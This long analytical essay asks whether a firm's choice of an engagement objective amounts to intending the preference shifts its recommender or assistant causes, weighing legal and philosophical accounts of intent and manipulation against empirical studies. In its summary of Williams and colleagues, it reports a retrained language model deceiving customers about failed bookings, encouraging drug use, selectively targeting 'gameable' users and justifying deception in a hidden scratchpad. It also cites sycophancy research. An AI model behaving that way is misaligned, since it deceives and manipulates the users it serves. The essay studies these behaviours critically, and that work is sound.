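# Whether a developer's choice of an engagement objective supplies the intent a trained system lacks

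## What does an engagement-trained system lack, and why does it matter?

Recommender systems pick the posts, videos or products that a person sees next. Assistants such as chatbots answer questions and give advice. Companies often train both, or choose between versions of them, based on measures of use, such as minutes watched, messages sent or the share of users who come back within a month. An engagement objective is a measure of use that a company trains or selects a system to raise.

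Such a system may change what people like as well as learn it. A preference shift is a lasting change in what users want or value that comes from using the system, such as a growing taste for angry political posts or a settled habit of taking one's troubles to a chatbot. If a man set out to change a friend's wants in this way for his own profit, most people would call it manipulation. But many definitions of manipulation require that someone intend the influence, and it is far from obvious that anyone does here. The engineers chose a number to maximize, and training adjusted the system to increase it. That process also produced the preference shift, which could happen without any mention of it in the code or the company's plans.

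A system's lack of intent could have legal consequences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that market manipulation must be intentional to break the law in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, so the legality of a trading algorithm's conduct could depend on whether anyone can find an intention behind it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a broader responsibility gap, in which a self-taught algorithm does something that would be a crime if a person did it with the right state of mind. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody is held responsible. The developer is the natural candidate to fill the gap, having chosen the objective and perhaps seen the results, but whether the developer can fill it depends on exactly what the system lacks.

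### From a metric to a changed user

A video feed can learn from watch time. The company's servers log how long a person stays on each video, and an update makes the choices that preceded long stays more likely. The log doesn't record why people stay. One person may stay because the video is good and another because last month's videos gave her a taste for that sort of thing, but both stays produce the same number, and the update reinforces whatever choices preceded them. So if some recommendations leave people wanting more of what the feed offers, training will tend to favour those recommendations, even though the code has no variable for wants.

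Carroll and colleagues set this out as a causal influence diagram, a graph with separate nodes for the system's decisions, for the relevant facts about the world, and for the rewards that training maximizes. At time $x$ the user is in some state $s_x$, which covers her tastes, beliefs and mood. The system shows her posts $a_x$ and collects a reward $r_x$. What she sees affects the state she is in next time, and that state affects the next reward:

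$$a_x \rightarrow s_{x+1} \rightarrow r_{x+1}$$

A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable when a path from the system's decision to its reward runs through that variable, because changing the variable is one way to increase the reward. In this diagram, the variable is the user.

The value of this path depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead training counts rewards. If training counts only $r_x$, the path above ends in a reward that isn't counted. If training counts the sum $r_x + r_{x+1} + \dots + r_{x+k}$, each later reward adds another route through the user's state. Suppose a recommendation reduces watch time by one minute today but leaves the user with a taste that adds a tenth of a minute on every later day. The system loses a minute over one day, but over thirty days it gains 2.9 minutes in return. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with addiction,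 which no recommender can cause in a single step but a capable one might cause over many.

A short horizon does not guarantee safety, though. Clickbait and angry posts can increase engagement within one step, and platforms have had to demote both manually. Some platforms have considered longer-term metrics, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues find this ironic because such metrics lengthen the horizon.

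A second loop surrounds the first. A company may train several versions of a system on a short-term metric, compare them on monthly retention, keep the winner and start again from there. None of the versions has a long-term objective, but the company is selecting them for a longer-term result. Carroll and colleagues think this outer loop of retraining and tuning might by itself push systems toward long-run manipulative strategies. The outer loop is more interesting for the question of intent because people run it.

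### What the experiments show

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a commercial feed as its owner runs it. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 people finished. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Switching had no detectable effect on party identification or dislike of the other party.

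Switching the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, barely changed people's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. That would also explain why an earlier study, which switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, found no political effect.

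So a more engaging feed can change people's attitudes, and removing it for seven weeks does not change them back. This is much of what the diagram predicts, but not all of it. The experiment compares whole feeds, so it cannot show that the change in attitudes made people use X more, and X may well have tuned its feed for things other than engagement. Views on a news story are also not quite wants or values, although policy priorities, which moved by 0.11 standard deviations, come close.

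A second experiment on X better isolates the effect of content, but it is weaker evidence about the engagement objective because the researchers chose the ranking themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked people's feeds in real time for ten days. The 1,256 participants felt less hostile to the opposing party when posts full of partisan hostility were moved down the feed, and more hostile when they were moved up. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the shift was about as large as the change the United States usually sees over three years. The result establishes that the order of a feed can change how people feel, but not whether an engagement objective would produce that order.

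*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration in language models. Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing the users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use among simulated users who wanted encouragement and telling customers that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful answers, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and behave properly with everyone else. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking people out of travelling.

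The experiments involved no real users, so nobody's preferences could shift, and a thumbs-up measures approval rather than use. The result on horizons also did not support the theory, since training over as many as ten steps did not make things significantly worse than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues blame unstable training, which may be right, but the claim about long horizons still rests more on the diagram than on their data.

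Later work gives mixed evidence on whether engagement incentives explain sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven leading models affirm users' actions 50% more often than people do, including when the user describes deceiving or manipulating someone. Such flattery raised users' trust in the models, and because it drives engagement, developers have little reason to curb it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), however, traces sycophancy through every checkpoint of models whose training is fully open. It finds that sycophancy arises mostly in pre-training and in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and that training on human preferences plays a secondary part. If this holds for commercial assistants too, much of the flattery is there before anyone optimizes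 for what users like. An engagement objective can still contribute, because a company that compares two flattering models and keeps the one that retains more users has selected for the flattery, wherever it came from. But one cannot infer from an assistant's sycophancy alone which reward produced it.

### An invented example

None of these studies follows a single case from the metric to the shift and back to the metric, so this report uses an invented one. The assistant, the firms and all the figures are fictional.

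A company has an assistant that 40% of new users still use after 30 days. Version B raises this to 43%. It also raises the share of users who would rather take a personal problem to the assistant than to a friend, from 10% to 16%. A filter could prevent this second increase, but it would reduce version B's gain in 30-day return from 3 points to 1.

The natural reading is that 2 of the 3 points come by way of the preference shift. (A real filter would probably remove some useful help as well, and then the shift would deserve less of the credit.)

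### An incentive is not yet an intention

Version B's training and selection rewarded the shift, but that doesn't establish whether version B intended it. A system can fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or got stuck in a poor solution, or act in line with one by chance. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they admit that there is no agreed way to measure this. Two other definitions are more exact.

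Ashton's comes from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result when four conditions hold:

1. Free agency: it could have done something else.
2. Knowledge: it is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. Foreseeable causality: by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. Aim: either it explicitly aims at the result, or it had other actions available that, by its own estimate, were less likely to cause the result.

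Carroll and colleagues summarize the fourth condition as a benefit to the system, but the second half of Ashton's wording can be met without one. An assistant that could predict the shift, and had a blander answer available that was less likely to cause it, would intend the shift even if it did nothing for retention. Ashton asks whether this is too strong and answers that courts do much the same, since they cannot observe a defendant's aim and have to infer it from the choice. That seems fair when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but for ordinary side effects it nearly erases the distinction between what an agent aims at and what it merely foresees.

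Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, draw that line with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. The precise version supposes an agent with probabilities over causal models and a utility for each way the world might turn out. The agent intends to affect some variables by doing $a$ if those variables belong to a minimal set $O'$ for which

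$$EU(a) \le \max_{a'} EU(a' \text{ with } O' \text{ held at the values } a \text{ would give it})$$

where $EU$ is expected utility and $a'$ ranges over a chosen set of alternatives. In words: once the agent can have $O'$ for free, it no longer has a reason to prefer $a$. Minimal means that no smaller part of $O'$ would be enough. A further clause picks out the intended value, which is the best one the agent thinks possible. (Carroll and colleagues report only Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for an intended action, which is that the action was at least as good as the alternatives. Almost anything an optimizer does would pass that, and it is silent about which results were intended.)

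Suppose an agent cares only about 30-day return, knows all the figures, and picks version B over the old version. Suppose also that the effects add up, with 2 points coming from the shift and 1 from B being more useful. If the shift were guaranteed whichever version the agent picked, the old version would have a return of 42% and B would still have 43%, so the agent would still pick B. If the extra usefulness were guaranteed as well, the old version would also reach 43%, and the agent would have no reason to prefer B. Both effects are needed to remove that preference, so under the definition the agent intends to affect both, and the shift is intended.

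If the model is redrawn without a variable for usefulness, B's other merits affect return directly. Guaranteeing the agent the shift without B is still not enough to make it give up B. Guaranteeing both the shift and the return is enough, but so is guaranteeing the return alone, so the set containing both is not minimal and the shift counts as a side effect. The two versions differ only in which variables the modeller chose to include, while the agent and the users are the same.

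Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the model. In their example, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track so that it hits a man and stops before killing five others. Whether the agent intends the man's death depends on whether the model has separate variables for hitting him and for killing him. This is awkward for engagement objectives, because whoever describes the system has considerable influence over what it counts as having intended.

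Both definitions, though, require the system to have some estimate of the change in the user. A simple recommender has a score for each item and a record of what people did afterwards, but it need not represent what users want, let alone forecast how that will change. Ashton notes that "model-free" learners, which learn which actions are rewarded without learning how the world works, may never explicitly predict the results of what they do. Such a system has influence over its users and an incentive to use it, but it lacks a representation of the change in the user that helps determine which action it chooses.

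The premise that the system has no intent may therefore be false of some systems. A language-model assistant is trained on a great deal of text about loneliness and dependence, and it can write out a plan before it answers. When Williams and colleagues gave their retrained models a hidden scratchpad, the models wrote justifications for their harmful answers, usually by appeal to the user's own good, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive the user for that good. These would be evidence of intent if the scratchpad reflected how the models arrived at their answers, but it may not have. Williams and colleagues suspect that the training distorted the reasoning into rationalizing whatever earned reward, and they draw no firm conclusion.

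Changing the situation would be a better test than reading the scratchpad. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar proposal, which is to alter how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If version B found a new way to get people to confide in it after its usual way stopped working, the premise would start to look doubtful. If it carried on as before, the behavior would look like a habit left by training.

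*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later formal account of intention, requires that the agent desire the result, and excludes side effects. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns against narrow definitions because they can leave unacceptable outcomes classed as unintended side effects. Criminal law treats such cases as oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent foresees as virtually certain. Oblique intent still requires foresight, so it does not apply to a recommender that forecasts nothing.

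### Three criteria, one assistant

There are broadly three ways to decide whether version B's influence counts as manipulation. Under an intent-based criterion, it counts only if someone or something intends it. Under an effect-based criterion, the answer depends on what the influence does to people, regardless of intent. Under an incentive-based criterion, it depends on whether training rewards the system for influencing people in the suspect way.

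Suppose version B is the simpler kind of system, which doesn't forecast its effect on users. The answer is then no under the intent-based criterion, applied to the system. It is yes under the incentive-based criterion, because about two-thirds of the gain that got version B selected came through the shift. It is probably also yes under the effect-based criterion, but that depends on whether it is bad for a person to prefer the assistant to a friend, which it might not be for someone with unkind friends.

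Carroll and colleagues give reasons why it is harder than it looks to drop intent and use one of the other two instead. A program that orders maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without that incentive. A system still trying out actions at random may once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, which looks more like an accident than manipulation. An incentive isn't necessary either, since an untrained system could in principle do the same things by luck.

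Relying on effects raises a different problem. People change anyway, so a harmful shift has to be measured against what the user's life would be like without the system, and it is unclear whether that means a random feed, a rival's feed or no feed. In the example, the old version serves as the baseline, and the difference is 6 points. But the old version may have already moved some of the 10%.

I think each criterion covers something the others don't, but only the intent-based one implies that version B has no manipulator.

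 That is why attention moves to the people who trained and chose it.

### Four firms

Lawyers grade a person's state of mind, and the grades that matter here follow the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted. A person acts with purpose, or intent in the strict sense, when a result is his end or his chosen means to it. He acts with knowledge when he is aware that a result is practically certain, but it is neither his end nor his means. He acts with recklessness when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk of a result. Ashton borrows a standard example of knowledge, in which a man blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance and has nothing against the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die.

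Now let four firms each launch version B without the filter. In none of them did anyone write the preference shift into the objective.

- Firm 1 never measures the shift and has no reason to suspect it.
- Firm 2 measures the shift and launches without testing whether it drives the gain in return.
- Firm 3 runs the filter test, learns that the gain drops from 3 points to 1 without the shift, and launches without the filter.
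- Firm 4 suspects the shift and cancels the survey that would show it.

In all four cases, the same assistant reaches similar users, and the share who would rather confide in it than in a friend rises from 10% to 16%. The firms differ only in what their people knew, tested or deliberately avoided learning.

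## Does choosing an engagement metric amount to intending manipulation?

On the day Firm 1 chooses 30-day return as its metric, its engineers are about to train new versions of the assistant and keep whichever one brings the most people back. Nobody has yet measured any effect or mentioned friends or confiding. The firm intends something by this choice, but to say what, we have to separate its ends and means from the side effects.

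### Ends, means and side effects

A person can do one thing intentionally and, by the same act, do another unintentionally. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, gives the example of someone who rings a doorbell and wakes a baby. He rings the bell intentionally, but if he doesn't know that the baby is asleep, he doesn't wake her intentionally. Similarly, by choosing its metric, Firm 1 gets more people to come back and, as it turns out, gets some of them to prefer the assistant to their friends. Proving that the firm meant to bring people back does not by itself prove that it meant to change whom they confide in.

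Much of the vocabulary for sorting such results comes from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A result is directly intentional when the prospect of it was part of what motivated the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but was not motivated by it. Bentham also divides directly intentional results into "ultimate" ones, which the person wants for their own sake, and "mediate" ones, which the person wants only for what they lead to.

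Bentham illustrates these distinctions with Sir Walter Tyrrel, whose arrow killed King William II on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, it was unintentional. If he shot at the stag knowing he was as likely to kill the king, the death was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king out of hatred, it was ultimately intentional, and if he did it to rob the body, it was mediately intentional.

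Firm 1 intends return visits mediately, since it wants them for the income. It never thought of the preference shift, so it didn't intend it, just as Tyrrel would not have intended the king's death if the possibility had never occurred to him. Modern criminal law counts a result as obliquely intended only if it looked virtually certain. Bentham requires only that it looked likely, but Firm 1 doesn't meet even that looser standard.

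Duff offers a test that is easier to apply. He holds that someone acts with the intention of producing a result if she acts as she does because she wants the result and believes her action might produce it. So she wouldn't have acted that way without the desire and the belief, and would have switched to a much more efficient way of getting the result if she had seen one. Duff derives the "test of failure" from this: if the result hadn't come about, would the action have failed?

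Suppose a teacher gives a student's essay a failing grade. He knows that this will hurt her and is rather pleased, because she has annoyed him all term. If he was only giving the essay the grade it deserved, he hasn't failed even if she turns out not to mind. Duff also applies the test to the real case of Mrs Hyam, who set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. Hyam's plan would have failed if the house hadn't caught fire or if nobody had been in danger, but not if nobody had been hurt. So she intended the fire, the danger and the fright, but not death or injury, although she foresaw them as likely.

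Firm 1's launch fails if its 30-day return rate stays at 40%. A rise to 43% would make it a complete success, even if everyone still took their troubles to their friends. By Duff's test, then, the firm does not intend the shift away from friends.

The test concerns the plan on which the agent acted, even if this second outcome was never available. Firm 1's plan had no step in which people came to prefer the assistant to their friends. Without that shift, return would have reached only 41%, and the firm might well have been disappointed, but it would not have known what was missing. An agent who knows all the figures, like the one in the calculation with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, is different because it can count on the shift.

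Firm 1 can at least intend the return visits, even though people there know little about how training will produce them. Duff thinks that a poor darts player can only hope to hit the triple twenty, not intend to, because too much of what decides where the dart lands is outside his control. Nor can someone intend to throw a double six unless he believes that the dice are loaded. Choosing an engagement objective is like loading the dice, because training and selection favour whatever raises return. The firm can therefore reasonably expect more return visits without knowing which behaviour will produce them.

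### Does "whatever works" include the shift?

Firm 1 has fixed the result and left the means open, and such a plan might seem to cover every means that training could find. Bentham's category of "indiscriminate" intention seems to fit. In another of his variations, Tyrrel means to hit the king in the leg or the hand or both, as it may happen. A product manager who thought "they'll either find it useful or get hooked, and I don't mind which" would be in the same position, and if the users got hooked, she could hardly say she hadn't intended it.

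But Tyrrel has the leg and the hand in mind, and the product manager has thought of people getting hooked. Firm 1 has no particular means in mind. If "whatever works" covered every route to higher return, including those nobody had imagined, the firm would intend some odd things. For example, if version B had raised return by giving people insomnia, Firm 1 would have intended the insomnia.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has a fuller account of what intending a means involves. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his example of two bombers who both want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about them and decided that destroying the plant justifies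 their deaths. Both bombers expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them as a means of weakening the enemy.

In *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman explains the difference by what each man has to do to carry out his intention. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He has to reject other plans that would interfere, such as a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. If the children move to another building, he has to change his target. Strategic Bomber does none of this. If the school empties the night before, he still bombs the plant as planned.

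Firm 1 treats return visits as Terror Bomber treats the deaths. Its engineers work out how to get more of them, reject features that would reduce them and make changes when the number falls. They do none of this for the preference shift. If the share of users who would rather confide in the assistant fell from 16% back to 10% while return visits held steady, the engineers would change nothing. The test about rejecting other plans is less clear-cut. If a button suggesting that the user call a friend lowered return visits, the firm would drop it, as it would if it intended the shift. But it would keep the button if return visits held steady, however many friends people called, whereas a firm that intended the shift would drop it.

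Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions don't reduce to desires and beliefs, because people settle on plans in advance and then reason from them. Duff builds his account from desires and beliefs, but the two approaches agree about Firm 1.

But they agree only as long as return visits and preferences are separate, which they are not entirely. Unless a firm locks people in, it gets them to return by getting them to want to return. This resembles what philosophers call the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the difficulty of telling a harm that is a side effect of someone's means from a harm so close to the means that he must intend it too, and reports no clear solution. Jonathan Bennett's version, which most people find too clever, is that even Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children dead, since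 it would be enough for them to seem dead until the war was over.

Firm 1 can make its distinction more easily. Duff distinguishes wanting something for itself from wanting it only as a means, as people want to go to the dentist. A user may want to return to the assistant only as a means, because it is good at tax forms, while still caring about the same things as before. A lasting wish to come back is, strictly speaking, a small preference shift, and Firm 1 does intend it, as does any business that wants regular customers. A shift in preference from friends to the assistant is a further change, and the firm's plan does not depend on it.

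The answer could change with a different metric, because the more directly a metric measures the suspect change, the harder it is to call that change a side effect. Suppose the firm had chosen to maximize the share of a user's personal conversations that take place with the assistant. That share can rise because people talk to the assistant more or because they talk to their friends less, and it would be hard to choose the metric without noticing this. Hours of use per day is an intermediate case, since those hours have to come from something else.

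Another way to include Firm 1 is to drop the question of whether it intends the harm. Warren Quinn's revision of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, singles out harm that comes from deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, even if the harm itself does not. Firm 1 involves its users in this way because it makes money when they come back. Quinn's distinction may explain some of the distaste for engagement metrics, but it also covers a gym whose members injure their backs while exercising. Quinn was asking how much justification a harm needs, which is a separate question from whether anyone has been manipulated.

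### What a manipulator has to intend

In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk use Iago as their model manipulator. He plants a handkerchief to make Othello falsely believe that Desdemona is unfaithful. Iago has a goal, a false belief he wants to cause, a weakness to exploit and a secret to keep. Of these, Firm 1 has only the goal, and theories of manipulation differ over how many of them a manipulator needs.

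In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Firm 1 intends to influence whether people come back, but it is less clear that it does so covertly. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk asks what must be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the influence. Most users can guess that a company wants them back. They don't know the mechanism, but neither does Firm 1, and it can't deliberately exploit a weakness it doesn't know about.

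Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, recounts a statement by Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, that the company knew it was creating something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". A firm that chose its metric on that understanding would come much closer to the definition, even though it would have chosen the same metric as Firm 1 and possibly used the same code.

Klenk thinks covertness is the wrong requirement anyway. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of baking may be manipulating buyers even if they know why she is doing it. A company whose website makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription manipulates customers who are fully aware of what it is doing. These are good counterexamples, but even without the covertness requirement, Firm 1 doesn't meet the definition of a manipulator, because it still isn't targeting a weakness.

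Robert Noggle's theory has no such requirement. In *Pressure, Trickery, and a Unified Account of Manipulation* (2020), he holds that a manipulator intends the other person to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief or an inappropriate desire or emotion, so a preference shift could qualify. Firm 1, however, doesn't think its users are making a mistake when they come back, and probably thinks they are choosing well.

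Critics of this theory describe cases much like Firm 1. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a designer who lets software compare versions of a web page and install the winner automatically. She only wants a good page, but ends up with one full of tricks. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an imaginary Instagram engineer trains a system to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by watch time. The system ends up showing propaganda urging insurrection, which some viewers love and others find repulsive but can't stop watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

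Klenk regards cases like the designer's as manipulation that Noggle's theory misses. That may be right, but the intuition that they are manipulation is partly a reaction to the web page and the videos, which are nasty whoever made them. The intuition that the designer or the engineer manipulated anyone is much weaker. One can think the engineer was careless and the viewers were badly treated without thinking he manipulated them. Noggle could accept this and blame the engineer for negligence.

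In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), Marcia Baron argues that the mens rea, or guilty state of mind, of a manipulator can combine an aim with recklessness. He aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He needn't intend to cause a mistake or think of himself as manipulating anyone. According to Cardiff University, most philosophers who work on manipulation hold a similar view, that the manipulator intends to get the target to do something and shows too little concern for the target as an agent.

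Firm 1 has the aim, but it isn't reckless in the Model Penal Code sense, because it can't consciously disregard a risk that it has no reason to suspect. If recklessness means only a lack of concern for how people come to their decisions, Firm 1 might be reckless simply because it never asked. The conscious version seems better for a theory meant to describe a guilty mind, but it protects Firm 1 only because the example gives the firm no reason to suspect the risk. A company that picks a retention metric today can read the experiments on X or the work of Williams and colleagues. If it knows this work and goes ahead without precautions, it may meet Baron's conditions when it chooses the metric, before it has measured anything in its own product.

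Firm 1 clearly satisfies only one of these four theories, Klenk's own. On his "indifference view", manipulation is influence toward some goal by a method that wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. A persuader picks an argument because it shows the listener why she should agree, while a manipulator picks whatever works. Klenk applies this to recommenders, and says that someone who sets one to display whatever engages people, rather than whatever would show them reasons, is using it manipulatively. Firm 1 keeps versions of its assistant because they raise return, regardless of whether they help anyone see reasons.

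Klenk doesn't think the choice of metric supplies a missing intention, though, and his view doesn't require one. The influence must not be accidental, but *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University post in his series, explains that a function can ensure this as well as an intention can. When a recommender's function is to maximize engagement, its influence on people is not accidental, whatever its designers had in mind.

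The indifference view covers too many cases. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments happen to win elections, and thinks she is still manipulating them. By the same reasoning, the one point of return that version B gained by being more useful is as manipulative as the two it gained through the preference shift, since Firm 1 would have kept either for the same reason. That seems wrong, or at least unhelpful to anyone deciding whether to install the filter. Klenk concedes that the view might imply that generative AI is necessarily manipulative, which would blur a real boundary. He suggests comparing what a system does with what it would have done if the aim had been to reveal reasons. This might separate the useful point from the other two, but the distinction would then depend mostly on what the assistant does to people,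 and little on the firm's indifference.

Jessica Pepp and colleagues propose a narrower theory, according to Cardiff University. An influence is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and if this tendency helps explain why the influence is there. The second condition rules out accidents. For example, a stranger's face in a restaurant might remind a recovering drinker of his ex and make him want a drink, but the stranger doesn't look that way because of its effect on him. The Instagram system satisfies the second condition because it shows the videos partly because of their effect on viewers. Version B would probably satisfy it too, if coming to prefer the assistant counts as bypassing rational decision-making. But on this theory the manipulator is the algorithm. Pepp and colleagues want companies to take precautions before releasing such systems, but don't claim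 that the companies intended to manipulate anyone.

### The defence that people return to what helps them

Many product teams would find this discussion unfair. They chose to measure return visits because people come back to things that are good for them, just as a restaurant with regulars is usually a decent one. A return after 30 days is also harder to win with a trick than a click is. On this defence, the firm intends to make something valuable and uses return visits to check whether it has.

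Duff's test shows whether a firm can rightly say this. Suppose return reaches 43% and a careful study then finds that users are no better off. If the firm would regard the launch as a failure, the users' benefit was part of its aim and return was only evidence of it. If the firm would still regard the launch as a success, return was the aim. People can deceive themselves about which sort of firm they work for, so it is better to look at what the firm does when return and users' benefit diverge, for instance at whether anyone has the authority to stop a launch that raises return but leaves users worse off.

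Return visits are weaker evidence of value than the defence supposes. They may have been a good sign before anyone trained on them, but training rewards every return visit alike, whatever brought the person back. A preference shift can also make the evidence look better. People who have come to prefer the assistant to their friends will return more often, and may well say they are happy with it if asked. The firm is then relying on the judgement of people whose idea of what is good for them has moved towards the product.

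This is a serious objection to relying on the metric, but it doesn't show that Firm 1 was insincere, just as following a broken compass doesn't show that someone didn't intend to go north. A firm that learns how unreliable the metric is and uses it anyway without checking has less of an excuse, and perhaps none under Baron's account.

### The chairman who didn't care

Firm 1 doesn't care how its number goes up, and to many people that sounds bad enough. The philosopher Joshua Knobe ran an experiment on this kind of indifference, published in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each person one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits. In one story he adds that it will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help.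 The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the prediction comes true.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally, even though his attitude is the same in both stories. Knobe found a similar gap, 77% against 30%, with a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his order moves soldiers into the line of fire or out of it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the chairman study with thousands of people in many countries, as part of the replication project *Many Labs 2*, and found a difference at least as large as the original.

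The meaning of the difference is much less settled. One explanation is that people's disapproval of an act affects whether they describe its effects as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. If someone diverts it onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, people may be inclined to say that he intended the death, whereas they call the same death a side effect if he does so to save five people. If so, an intent-based criterion for manipulation would be circular, because people would infer the intention from their judgment that the influence was wrong, and then cite the intention to show that it was wrong.

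Fred Adams and Annie Steadman (2004) think the effect arises because people avoid saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, which in conversation sounds like excusing him. Edouard Machery (2008) thinks that people treat a downside as intentional when someone accepts it to get something else. His example has no moral content. A man orders the largest smoothie in a shop and learns either that the price has gone up by a dollar or that the drink comes in a commemorative cup. He doesn't care either way. People are much readier to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally than that he got the cup intentionally.

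Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle (2010) let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did. People rarely chose "intentionally", which they distinguished from "knowingly" even though the act was immoral. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people regard indifferent profit-seeking as intentional harm in the strict sense. It seems more likely that a yes-or-no question about intention gives them no good way to say that he knew about the harm and should have cared.

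Years before the experiment, Duff drew a distinction that fits these answers well. He separates what a person *intends* from what he does *intentionally*. For Duff, to say that someone did something intentionally is to hold him responsible for it, and a person is responsible for a foreseen side effect if it gave him a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn marks the snow intentionally only if there was a reason to leave it unmarked. Harm to the environment is a reason against the programme, so the chairman is responsible for it. Helping the environment is not a reason against the programme, and it wasn't his reason for acting either, so he didn't help intentionally. On this reading, most of Knobe's participants were right in both cases, and none of them had to think that the chairman *intended* the harm. By the test of failure he didn't, since he would have been content with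 higher profits and an unharmed environment.

So the experiment mainly shows that people hold a man responsible for a harm he knew about and didn't care about. It gives much less support to the claim that indifference turns a side effect into a purpose. It also has very little bearing on Firm 1, because the vice-president had told Knobe's chairman what the programme would do. Without that warning, the chairman would not have been accepting a harm or ignoring a reason against the programme, and he would have had nothing in particular to be indifferent to. Firm 1 is in that position when it chooses its metric. Its indifference would resemble the chairman's only if someone had first told it about the 16%.

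## What changes when the firm sees the effect and keeps the system?

Unlike Firm 1, Firms 2 and 3 had warning of the preference shift before launch. Each ran a trial that gave some new users the old version of the assistant and others version B. Each found the shift, 16% against 10%, and launched version B anyway.

A firm may keep a system after seeing its effect without having meant the effect to happen. Keeping the system shows *knowledge* if the firm now foresees the effect, and *reliance* if the firm is counting on the effect to produce the gain in retention. It may also amount to *ratification*, a legal term for approving an act after someone else has done it. A firm can know about an effect without relying on it, and only reliance makes the effect a means to the firm's end.

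### Both firms know

Users were assigned to the two versions at random, so in a large enough trial, version B must have caused the six-point difference. If a million new users then get version B, either firm can be practically certain that about 60,000 of them will come to prefer the assistant because of it. Not knowing which users these will be doesn't excuse the firm, just as someone who poisons a few jars in a supermarket isn't excused by not knowing who will buy them.

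Both firms are now in the same position as Knobe's chairman after the vice-president told him about the harm. They may already count as manipulators under Baron's theory, since they now consciously disregard the effect, but conscious disregard doesn't by itself meet a criterion that requires purpose.

### What the filter test adds

Firm 2 doesn't know how the shift and the higher return rate are connected. At least three arrangements would produce exactly the same figures:

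- People come to prefer the assistant to their friends, and therefore come back more.
- People come back more because version B is better at tax forms, say, and after enough visits they start to confide in it.
- Version B has a warmer manner, which brings people back and also, separately, gets them to confide.

Preventing the shift would lower the return rate only if the shift causes people to come back. If return visits cause the shift, or if the warm manner causes both, the rate would stay at 43%.

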